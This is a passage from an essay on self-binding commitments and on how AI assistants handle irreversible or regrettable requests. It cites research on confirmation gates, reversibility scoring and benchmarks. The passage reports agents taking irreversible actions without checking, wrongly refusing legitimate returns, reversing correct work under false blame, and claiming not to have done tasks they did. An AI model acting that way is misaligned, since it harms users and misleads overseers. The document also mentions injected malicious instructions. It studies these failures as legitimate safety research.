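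Lack of interest is probably not the main reason. Nearly half of 200 psychiatric patients in a survey that Vars led were willing to join such a list, according to the University of Alabama School of Law's *Study Supports Do Not Sell Voluntary Waiting Period for Gun Sales*. But saying yes to a researcher is easier than taking a form to the police. Few patients are likely to hear of the option from their doctors. *Mitigating Firearm Suicide with Trusted Messengers in Health Care* (Ulrich and Devaney, 2025) cites a survey in which over 90% of Virginia psychiatrists didn't know about the state's list, though over 80% thought it a useful idea.

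Signing up can also be inconvenient. Washington at first required people to go to a courthouse. Cooke reports in *Colorado's 'do not sell' firearms registry on pace to go live* that registrations rose by more than 50% once people could sign up online, though the numbers were very small, with a record of 13 people in a year. Colorado planned to open an online list by the end of 2026.

Opponents think the lists trap people. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2025), the California Rifle and Pistol Association called a proposed California list an attempt to "entrap people at a vulnerable moment in their lives", and Gun Owners of California warned that others could coerce people into joining and that removal might take too long. The bill would have required people to stay on the list for 14 days, and getting off it would have taken another 21 to 30 days. It failed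 in February 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 320* (2025).

The worry about vulnerable moments is reasonable, but in most of these states a mistaken sign-up keeps a person from buying a gun for only a month or two. Coercion is harder to rule out. Washington forbids anyone to make enrollment a condition of a job, benefits or services, but that doesn't stop a controlling partner from forcing someone to enroll. Someone who needs a gun for protection from that partner could be seriously harmed by a 30-day wait. Supporters answer, as *Suicide prevention and mood disorders* argues, that joining is itself an exercise of self-determination, which is true of people who choose freely but doesn't help to identify those who don't.

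### Putting money at stake

The best experiments on self-binding involve money, and several took place in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 2006) reports a trial of a savings account at a rural bank. The account paid ordinary interest, but customers couldn't withdraw their money until a date or target sum they had chosen, except in a documented emergency such as a hospital stay. The researchers chose at random who would get the offer, and 202 of the 710 customers who received it (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, even though most people had turned it down.

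Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher contract than a locked account, which only delays people's access to their own money, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Still, the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and a surprise test at twelve months found that the effect lasted.

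The three-point increase is an average over everyone offered the contract, including the 89% who refused. If the contract affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11). Most signers still failed and lost their deposits. Whether the contract was good for signers as a group depends on how one weighs the health of a few against the money lost by a larger number.

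In Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), savers designed their own contracts, choosing their regular deposit and the penalty for stopping. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of those who took the contract defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that many people knew they would be tempted but underestimated how strongly, so they chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

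A weak commitment can be worse than either a strong one or none, and competent adults often choose the weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a payment is worth $6 to a saver when she is tempted. If she has set herself a penalty of $8, she makes the payment and loses nothing. If the penalty is $4, she skips the payment and loses $4, so she would have been better off with no penalty. Anyone who agrees to hold a person to a promise should ask what happened the last time that person tried to keep it.

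### Commitment against flexibility

A strong commitment has its own drawback, because a saver who can't touch her money can't use it when her roof collapses. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analyzed this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). In a simple version of their model, a person divides her money between spending now, c, and saving, k. How much she needs to spend now is θ, which she will learn only later. When she plans ahead, she wants to maximize

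θu(c) + w(k),

where u and w are the values she puts on spending and on saving. When the time comes, temptation makes her care less about the future, and she maximizes θu(c) + βw(k), with β below 1. This leads to the same choice as maximizing (θ/β)u(c) + w(k), so she spends as if her need were θ/β. If β is 0.8, a need of 1 makes her act as if it were 1.25.

If she asks for a large withdrawal, her bank can't tell whether she has a real need of 1.25 or an ordinary need of 1 and a strong temptation. If it could, she would arrange for it to release the money for real needs, as the Philippine bank did for hospital stays. When only she knows her need, Amador and colleagues show that the best plan always includes a minimum amount of saving. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, the plan requires nothing else, and she can do as she likes with the rest of her money. The more her needs might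 vary, and the weaker her temptation, the more freedom she should leave herself.

People's choices between commitment and flexibility may therefore reveal whether they think their problem is temptation or uncertainty. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used this idea to study why people say they value privacy but give their data away for little in return. In an online experiment that put prices on precommitment and on flexibility, participants favored flexibility. Cofone concludes that they are mainly unsure what will happen to their data, rather than giving in to temptation, and that the law should make it easier to change one's mind about sharing it. John's savers are a reason for caution, because people who underestimate their own temptation will also prefer flexibility, so the preference alone doesn't show that temptation is weak.

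### Why a delayed exit can do better

A delay can separate needs from temptations without anyone inspecting the person's reasons, provided the needs last longer. Take 100 people with locked savings accounts. Over the year, 60 of them feel a passing urge to spend the money, and each would lose $50 by giving in. Another 20 learn something that changes their plans, such as that a child has won a place at a better school. Each of these loses $200 if the money stays locked, or $20 if it arrives a week late. During a week's wait, 45 of the 60 drop the idea and 15 go ahead. (All these numbers are invented.)

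| Release rule | Loss from temptation | Loss from unmet or delayed needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant exit | 60 × $50 = $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| No exit | $0 | 20 × $200 = $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Exit after a week | 15 × $50 = $750 | 20 × $20 = $400 | $1,150 |

The delayed exit does much better than the other options, but only because the urges are short and the needs can wait. If all 60 urges lasted the whole week, the delay would cost $3,400, more than letting people out at once. If the 20 needs were so urgent that a week's delay was as bad as a refusal, the delay would cost $4,750, more than having no exit. An exception for documented emergencies would help in that case, as long as the bank could check the documents quickly.

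The example also depends on people dropping their requests when the urge passes. Virginia's statute starts the 21 days after a single written request and doesn't require the person to confirm it at the end. Someone who applies on a terrible night and feels better by the weekend could come off the list three weeks later because they forgot to withdraw the request. As with the email account, the default matters, and a better rule would keep the ban in place unless the person asked again after the wait.

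## What AI assistants are told to do, and what they do, before an irreversible action

Operators of gambling registers and locked savings accounts set release rules in advance, so nobody has to judge whether a particular request is wise. An AI agent told at one in the morning to erase fifteen years of email may have no such rule. Its actions then depend on how its developer trained it and what the email service allows.

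### What developers ask for

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should respect a user's right to decide "things within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It should be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing for human approval is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

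These aims conflict for the email user. The account belongs to the user, which is a reason to delete it, but the user may miss the photographs for decades. Askell and colleagues don't rank these considerations but ask Claude to balance them. The bug example suggests that Claude should state its concerns and then comply, but it is a weak guide here because a programmer can usually reverse a bad fix.

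Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they consider excessive caution a real harm. But they accept that clear rules make sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability matters, or when judgment may not be reliable enough. Permanently deleting someone's only copy of something fits that description well, so a fixed rule requiring Claude to confirm first would be consistent with their approach.

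OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions more clearly, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of an application's developer, then the user's. A model should do what the user asks unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. The rules that nobody can override mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law, so they would rarely stop people from deleting their own files. When two of a user's instructions contradict each other, the later one normally wins, so a self-binding request would normally give way if the user later asked the model to ignore it.

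OpenAI also wants its models to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it because the model misunderstood. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask when necessary. But it shouldn't ask about everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

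Asking a clarifying question would save the files on the desktop, but it would do little for the email user, who said "permanently delete" and meant it. Under OpenAI's order of priority, the model should probably delete the emails. Claude has more reason to mention the photographs first, although the user would still decide. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

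### Which actions an agent can undo

An agent can take extra care with irreversible actions only if it can identify them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of actions. They count an action as restorable only if there is a full record of the previous state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
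|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking something up in a database | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Saving changes in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a database table (deleting it can leave a trace) | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
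| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can reverse it or make up for it | Sending a message to someone outside the organization | Never act without explicit approval |

The message is in the last class even if the sender can delete it, because neither deleting it nor restoring a backup can make the people who read it forget what it said.

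Undoing an action can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added an edit to a different paragraph, as a colleague might. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the setting. When researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

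People also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the project's draft list on only 75. He placed 67 in a higher class, partly because he made different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the result. A label such as "irreversible" is therefore a judgment about a particular situation, and a developer who relies on such a label should test whether recovery works.

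An agent can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by preparing for it. Waghmare and Sufi count an otherwise irreversible change as restorable if the system first saves a copy and confirms that the copy exists. Downloading the fifteen years of letters before deleting the account would make the loss recoverable, which no surgeon can do before a sterilization. The agent would have to tell the user about the copy, since the user might want the letters gone for good.

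### Scoring reversibility

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility between 0 and 1. A person first lists the ways to undo each action and gives each way a weight w for how confident they are that it works. Before the agent acts, the system looks for a way to undo the action. The baggage, seat and voucher examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
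| Exact inverse | Adding a bag to a booking, then removing it | w |
| Inverse that works under a condition | Changing seats while the old seat is still free | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation with a loss | Cancelling a booking for a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Using something up | Redeeming a single-use voucher | 0 |
| Effect outside the system | Returning a delivered order | 0 |

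POLAR gives a series of steps the score of its worst step and blocks anything below 0.80. If w is 0.95 and the fee counts as a loss of 0.10, the cancellation scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and goes ahead. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.20, the cancellation scores 0.76 and is blocked. In either case, adding one irreversible step would lower the score of the series to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers often have good reason to ask for. One model's score there fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

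The best results were for weaker models on the airline tasks, but these may have little to do with reversibility, since an unreliable agent may do better when anything stops it from acting. For one of these models, a stripped-down version of the system that refused nearly every change to a booking raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in a separate run.

Kang and colleagues note that their score doesn't measure whether the user authorized the action. If a customer has decided to return a pair of shoes, an agent shouldn't refuse just because it can't reverse the return. Reversibility is a good guide to when an agent should check with the user, but not to whether the action is right.

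### Whether agents stop when they should

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or contradictory instructions, that means the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

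The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act but held back in only 59% of those where they should not act. OpenAI asks for extra care with tasks that would change something, but the models refused or asked about as often on those tasks (63%) as on requests for information (62%).

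In one task, a user with contradictory requirements for a new flight asked the agent to cancel the old one and rebook. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it did the task anyway and then told the user it had not.

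Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame this partly on how developers test agents. Many tests reward only finished tasks. In one database test, an agent that correctly guesses which record to change scores the same as one that checked. An agent that stops to ask may get no credit.

One proposed safeguard is software around the agent that blocks an action if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if the user hasn't approved a binding commitment. In 144 scenarios, this software blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions, while 75 to 92% of the authorized scenarios remained usable.

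Those figures are less impressive when hazardous requests are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were hazardous, the software would stop about nine of them at these rates, but it would also obstruct between 79 and 248 of the 990 legitimate ones. Everyday requests are probably easier to recognize as legitimate than the test scenarios were, so the actual number obstructed may be lower. Obstructed users can also often supply the missing detail and carry on.

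### What the agent can see

Newer models are much better at noticing a warning sign, but they still depend on there being one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling the flight reservation of a customer named Sophia Silva. The search reported two matches but displayed only one reservation. Of 36 earlier models, 23 cancelled the reservation they could see in more than half of their attempts. When the search displayed both reservations, only 6 did so. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked up the second reservation every time and never cancelled either one.

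When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, the same three models went ahead in 93 to 100% of attempts. The result looked exactly like one for a customer with a single reservation, so nothing in it indicated that they should stop.

The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers fixed this by making the search require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. When customers knew their street, the agents never changed the wrong account, and they completed as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postal code.

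Telling agents to be more careful worked less well. When a second match was reported, an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized cut the share of attempts in which earlier models still acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one match and nothing was wrong. The street check avoided both errors because it gave the agent better information, whereas the instruction mostly made the agent less likely to act at all.

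Being able to undo an action helped less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a way to reverse their actions, the more cautious ones became more willing to act. But of the 12 that acted despite a reported second match, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of those cases. Sophia Silva can't ask for her reservation back if she doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong one.

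### Buying without asking

An agent may know exactly what a user wants and still not have permission to buy it. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave sixteen models shopping tasks with a stated spending limit. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models went ahead with 91 to 99% of otherwise suitable purchases below the limit, whether the price was 12% or 90% of it. When the price was 20% above the limit, they went ahead with only 0.4%.

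The models were much less consistent about purchases that the shopper couldn't return, and their decisions depended heavily on a few words from the user. With cautious instructions, they declined to buy final-sale clothing on their own 92% of the time. With the most permissive instructions, which told them to just buy the best match, they declined 17% of the time. An agent can apply a spending limit by comparing two numbers, but it has to use judgment to decide whether a sale is too final to go through without asking.

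People don't agree about this either. Fifteen people read shoppers' profiles and said how far they would let an agent go in the shopper's place. Even when the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were allowed, they let the agent buy automatically in only 26 of 63 answers. In 33 they wanted it to confirm first, and in 4 they didn't want it to buy at all. Overall agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

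Some of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between people. Given 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple statistical model could typically predict with 79% accuracy whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. But a person's answers about clothes were little help in predicting their answers about hotels. The participants were also playing a role, with none of their own money at stake, and two of them were among the researchers.

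When the researchers gave each agent a short list of one person's preferences, the rate of unauthorized purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points. But the share of allowed purchases that the agents failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. Learning a user's preferences can bring an assistant closer to what that user wants, but these agents still became more cautious overall.

### Confirmation steps

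A confirmation step stops an agent from taking an action until the user approves it. The best evidence that a similar safeguard prevents damage comes from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which examines what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a problem. In one task, a manager blames a correctly installed security certificate for a fault. The agent can't check the claim because the facts that would settle it are on another company's system, so it should leave the certificate in place and ask for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that removing the certificate would disable the website's secure connection, but removed it anyway.

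Across 365 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 60%, the highest. The researchers then tried several remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four agent programs.

| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule requiring new evidence before the agent reverses verified work | 13.2% |
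| A gate that holds back irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same gate, switched on only when the agent seems to be giving in to the accusation | 10.8% |

The fall from 41.9% to 11.9% is large, but it doesn't show what confirmation alone would achieve, because the agent could also pass the gate by citing evidence. The written rule did almost as well without any gate. Every accusation in the test was false, so the experiment also can't show how often these remedies would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.

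An agent can ignore a written rule, but not a confirmation step. The step also gives the decision to someone who may know things the agent doesn't, such as which Sophia Silva is asking. But the prompt has to include the relevant facts. "Cancel this reservation?" would not help a user who doesn't know that there are two.

### The cost of asking too often

Waghmare and Sufi applied a cautious policy to records of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at work to estimate how many approvals the policy would require. Asking before every action that they classed as compensable or worse, or that might leak data, would have produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary tasks, about three for every two tasks. Only 119 (15%) of the 770 ordinary tasks that the model completed successfully would have gone through without a request.

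Asking only about the most serious actions would have cut the number of prompts to 1,087. But in some of the recorded tasks, an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in material that the agent read. The researchers traced 29 harmful actions to these attacks. The cautious policy would have stopped all 29, and the more relaxed one only 9.

These counts don't measure how people respond to the prompts, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. A user who has approved thirty harmless actions in a row may well approve the thirty-first without reading it, just as patients sign consent forms they haven't understood. Shimizu and colleagues cite research suggesting that constant requests for confirmation exhaust people, but neither they nor Waghmare and Sufi observed users answering prompts. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a study in which interrupting at moments of real uncertainty worked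 better than full automation or full manual control.

If people do stop reading, asking less often could prevent more mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are mistakes (all numbers here are invented). If it asks for approval every time, a tired user who notices 30% of the mistakes will catch three. If it asks about only the 100 least reversible actions, those might include eight of the mistakes, and a user who notices 90% of them will catch about seven. But a user who stayed that alert through all 1,000 prompts would catch nine. Developers therefore need to know how quickly users' attention declines. They could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request and recording how many people approve it.

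Shimizu and colleagues tested a way for a shopping agent to ask for confirmation less often. Before each purchase, a second, cheaper model checked whether the product information addressed the shopper's main concern, and the agent asked for confirmation only if it didn't. With the most permissive instructions, the agent asked 181 times, compared with 657 if it had asked before every purchase. The check also prevented every purchase in which the evidence about the product was missing or contradictory. But the second model didn't check whether the shopper could return the item, so the agent would still buy a well-described final-sale coat without asking. A better check would also require confirmation for final-sale items.

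Even when the user reads it carefully, a confirmation prompt mainly catches the agent's mistakes. If the agent is about to delete the wrong account, the user will notice and stop it, but a user who is still angry will probably approve deleting the right account.

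## When an AI assistant should defer, pause or hold a person to an earlier wish

A confirmation prompt alone is not enough to protect people from their own mistaken requests. Doctors, lawmakers and gambling registers use other safeguards, but a doctor can examine the person making the request and a register controls access to gambling, while an AI assistant can often do neither. Apart from confirmation steps, nobody appears to have tested these safeguards in assistants, so we must mostly infer from medicine and law how well they would work.

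### Information

An assistant can explain a decision more patiently than staff at a busy clinic can, and at any hour. It can use plain words and ask the user to explain the decision back, a method called teach-back. Before deleting an account, it can check what the account holds. The legal tests for what a doctor must disclose carry over fairly well to assistants. *Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose the risks that matter to the particular patient, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may know which facts matter to its user.

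An assistant can also easily slant the facts. Opening the happiest photograph in an archive puts pressure on a user, whereas saying that the archive holds 4,000 photographs only informs them. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang points to research showing that people trust machines too readily. Users might even accept an assistant's false claims about what they value, then make those claims true by acting on them.

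Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could weaken users' judgment. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. The models rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, to take over the user's moral judgments, and to take over actions that should express the user's values.

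| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in talk about software development | below 1% |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
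| Signs that the user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The figure for relationships is the most relevant here, because people probably make many of their hasty requests after quarrels and breakups. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The last two rows are probably undercounts, since few people come back to tell an assistant they regret its advice.

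The first four rows measure risk rather than harm, and the ratings are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Users approved of the riskier conversations more often than average, so a developer can't rely on approval ratings to find slanted advice.

### Capacity

Human assessors don't rely only on a person's answers in a structured capacity interview. They can also smell alcohol or send a husband out of the room. An AI assistant could ask all the same questions, but it can't do either of those things and may have only text to go on. It also may not know who is typing, so a jealous partner with an unlocked phone could ask it to delete an account as easily as the owner could.

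Text does contain some warning signs. Suppose an assistant looks for severe vulnerability in 30,000 conversations. At the rate in the table, about 100 of the users are severely vulnerable. If the assistant recognizes 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (both accuracy figures are invented), it flags 1,585 people, and only about 6% of the flags are correct. Refusing all 1,585 people would be a bad policy, but asking each of them a kind question would do little harm.

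This suggests that an assistant should presume a user has capacity, as the Mental Capacity Act does, and treat warning signs as a reason to slow down or suggest talking to someone, rather than as a finding that the user can't decide.

### Delay

A developer can add a delay with almost no effort or expense, and a user can usually avoid it by deleting the files by hand or asking another assistant. That makes the delay less protective, just as a handgun waiting period protects less when buyers live near a state border, but it also means the delay does little harm to a user whose wish is settled. An assistant can also adjust the wait to the request, which is hard to do by statute. It might wait overnight before carrying out a deletion requested in anger, while a user whose former partner has guessed the password shouldn't have to wait at all.

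Often the assistant can do something useful immediately. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer of software that checks an AI system's objectives before the system acts on them. When the checks conflict or the evidence is too thin, one option is a "reversible holding action", a step that the system can undo while it finds out more. For example, an assistant could hide files before deleting them. The proposal is a design without experimental results, but the holding action is sensible and easy to build.

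### An independent check

The obvious second assessor is another AI model. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes one that checks an agent's planned action against rules the user has chosen, as strictly as the user has specified. If the rules conflict or don't clearly cover the action, it can pause and ask the user. It also applies some basic safety rules that the user can't switch off.

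Such a checker might catch an agent that ignores the user's rules, but it is less independent than a second doctor because it gets the same text as the first model and may make the same mistakes. Uncertain cases also go back to the person whose judgment is in question.

A friend might be better than an assistant at checking a decision, so an assistant could let users, while calm, name someone to contact, as the voluntary do-not-sell lists for guns in Washington and Colorado do. The assistant should not choose the contact itself, since it could pick the person who is pressuring the user. For the most serious decisions, the check has to come from people with the training and authority to make it, such as the doctors who assess requests for assisted dying.

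### Which wish an assistant should follow

Binding is the hardest safeguard to transfer to AI assistants, because the assistant has to refuse its own user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a well-aligned assistant as one that balances the claims of its user, its developer and society. But when a user asks to be held to an earlier wish and later wants something else, the competing claims come from the same person.

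*Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper by Michael Schrage of MIT, builds on Schelling's idea that a person's present and future selves are players in a game. By default, an agent follows whichever self is typing. To correct this, Schrage proposes a charter, a set of standing instructions that the user writes after reflection and away from temptation. In it, the user tells the agent not to treat the latest instruction as automatically superior, which reverses OpenAI's usual rule.

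For example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more, then at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. Schrage writes that the agent "doesn't comply or refuse" but records the conflict and brings it to the user's attention. For important decisions, it asks what has changed since the rule was made, a much better question than "Are you sure?" But a tired executive can invent an answer, and if the offer expires at midnight, an agent that only records the conflict has in effect refused.

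Lang considers advisers that help users become who they want to be. Suppose a user has told an adviser that she wants to be a vegetarian. When the adviser reminds her of this, she denies it. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her values, or she may be giving in to temptation and making excuses. "I never wanted that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer want that" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

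Lang would have the adviser and the user reason together. The user must explain a sudden, large and poorly motivated change more fully than a small one. She only has to show that her values have changed, and need not defend the new ones. The adviser may decline to revise its picture of her, but it may not veto her choice. That works for advice, but an agent that declines to revise its picture of a gambler, and therefore won't place his bet, has vetoed the bet. The method also favors people who argue well.

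Chang goes further, arguing from the story of Odysseus that if a later self is predictably "captured", refusing its request protects the person's agency. The argument fits the Sirens, whose effect on sailors is well known. It is less convincing for a gambler who is calm and well informed on Friday, because someone has to decide that he is captured and could then treat his objection as further proof.

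Another approach is to ask what the person will think afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write τ for the whole course of events and θ<sub>T</sub> for the person's preferences at the end of it. An assistant's way of acting is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε,

where D is how dissatisfied the person would be on looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. An assistant could pass this test by talking the person into being satisfied, so Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far it may shift people's beliefs and preferences. Even then, the assistant has to act on Friday without knowing what the gambler will think at the end of the month. And after a death, there is no later view to consult.

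A more cautious rule from earlier research accepts only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Often few actions besides doing nothing meet this standard, so an assistant following the rule would rarely help anyone.

### Predicting what a patient would want

A model of someone's values might be more useful when nobody can ask the person. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model trained on a patient's own writings and earlier treatment decisions. If the patient could no longer decide, it would estimate which treatment they would have chosen. An earlier proposal relied on the preferences of people of similar age and background. Critics had objected that those preferences were the wrong kind of evidence because they gave no information about the patient's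 own reasons.

Training on personal data answers part of that objection. Lang quotes a deeper one from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". This is a strong reason to ask people who can still answer instead of relying on a prediction, but a weaker one when the patient is unconscious and the alternative is a relative's guess. Even an accurate prediction would lack the authority that Ronald Dworkin gives to an earlier decision, because the patient never actually decided. The predictor's accuracy would also be hard to check in the cases that matter, so relatives and doctors should treat its output as one piece of evidence.

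### Power over the user

An assistant that enforces an old wish gains power over its user because it stores the wish, interprets it and judges whether the conditions for releasing the user have been met. The company that runs the assistant can change how it does these things with an update, and may profit from the result. Schrage warns that an agent without a charter takes on whatever goal its platform pursues, and that an employer could use records of employees' broken commitments for surveillance. Lang compares submitting to a "dictatorial AI assistant" with selling oneself into slavery.

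The people who most want an assistant to hold them to an earlier wish may also be the ones it could harm most. Sharma and colleagues found users who called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Such cases were rare, but a feature that let people bind themselves this way would probably attract these users.

The objection is serious enough to justify strict limits. An assistant should bind only its own actions. For example, it may refuse to place a bet, but it may not lock the user out of a bank account. The arrangement should have an end date and a release rule that the user can read at any time. Within these limits, the assistant resembles a friend who won't lend money for a bet, and has far less power than a hospital that detains a patient. It therefore can't stop a determined gambler, who can open the betting site without it. Anyone who needs a stronger restriction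 should get it from a register with public rules.

### Erasing a photo archive after a breakup

On the night her relationship ends, a woman tells her AI assistant to permanently erase six years of photographs. The assistant knows that the archive includes the last pictures of her late father, and that her former partner can also open it.

The assistant should immediately hide the archive, turn off the feature that shows her old pictures each morning, and offer to end her former partner's access. These steps probably give her most of what she wants that night. It should mention the pictures of her father once, without displaying them, and offer to save them separately. It should also tell her that she may not be entitled to erase the only copies of any photographs her former partner added.

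An overnight wait before the final deletion seems justified, because the delay does her little harm and the loss would be permanent. The assistant should say openly that it is waiting and that she can delete the archive herself. If she gives a reason for urgency, for instance that the archive contains intimate pictures her former partner might copy, the assistant should delete those pictures at once. The next day it should ask whether she still wants the rest deleted. If she says yes, it should delete the rest without arguing again, even if it expects her to regret this in ten years. If she doesn't answer, the archive should stay hidden.

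### A month without betting

On the first of the month, a man tells his assistant, "do not let me place bets this month". On the thirteenth he demands that it lift the block, because a match starts in an hour.

Much depends on what the assistant said and asked on the first. If it won't remember the conversation, it should have told him so, because he may otherwise rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist, as Jessica nearly did with a directive that most professionals never opened. If it will remember, it should have asked what counts as a bet and how he could end the arrangement early. It could also have suggested a self-exclusion register such as Gamstop, although Gamstop's shortest term is six months.

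Suppose they agreed that he could end the block by asking, waiting two days and asking again. On the thirteenth, the assistant should remind him of this, start the two-day wait and decline to place the bet. It can ask what has changed, but it shouldn't judge his answer, since the wait already separates passing urges from lasting wishes. It should lift the block if he asks again on the fifteenth and leave it in place if he doesn't. He should be able to withdraw money from his betting account throughout, because that isn't a bet.

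If he and the assistant never agreed on a release rule, the assistant has to interpret the one sentence he said. If it was "I'm not going to bet this month," he only made a resolution, and he can drop it whenever he likes. If it was "Do not let me," he asked for help against a later request, so obeying that request at once would defeat the purpose. But a single sentence is weak grounds for refusing him for eighteen days. Waiting a day and then doing as he asks would be a reasonable compromise.

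### A lawful application and a suicidal crisis

A Californian woman with terminal cancer asks an assistant to help her apply for assisted dying. The assistant can explain the state's procedure, help her write to her doctor, prepare questions about palliative care and keep track of the dates.

None of this help is irreversible, because a doctor can still examine her and say no. The assistant should not add a waiting period or a capacity test, since many patients apply late and some die before the process is complete. It should still pay attention to what she writes. If she mentions months of hopelessness, or a son who complains about the cost of her care, it can encourage her to tell the doctor and to ask to see the doctor alone.

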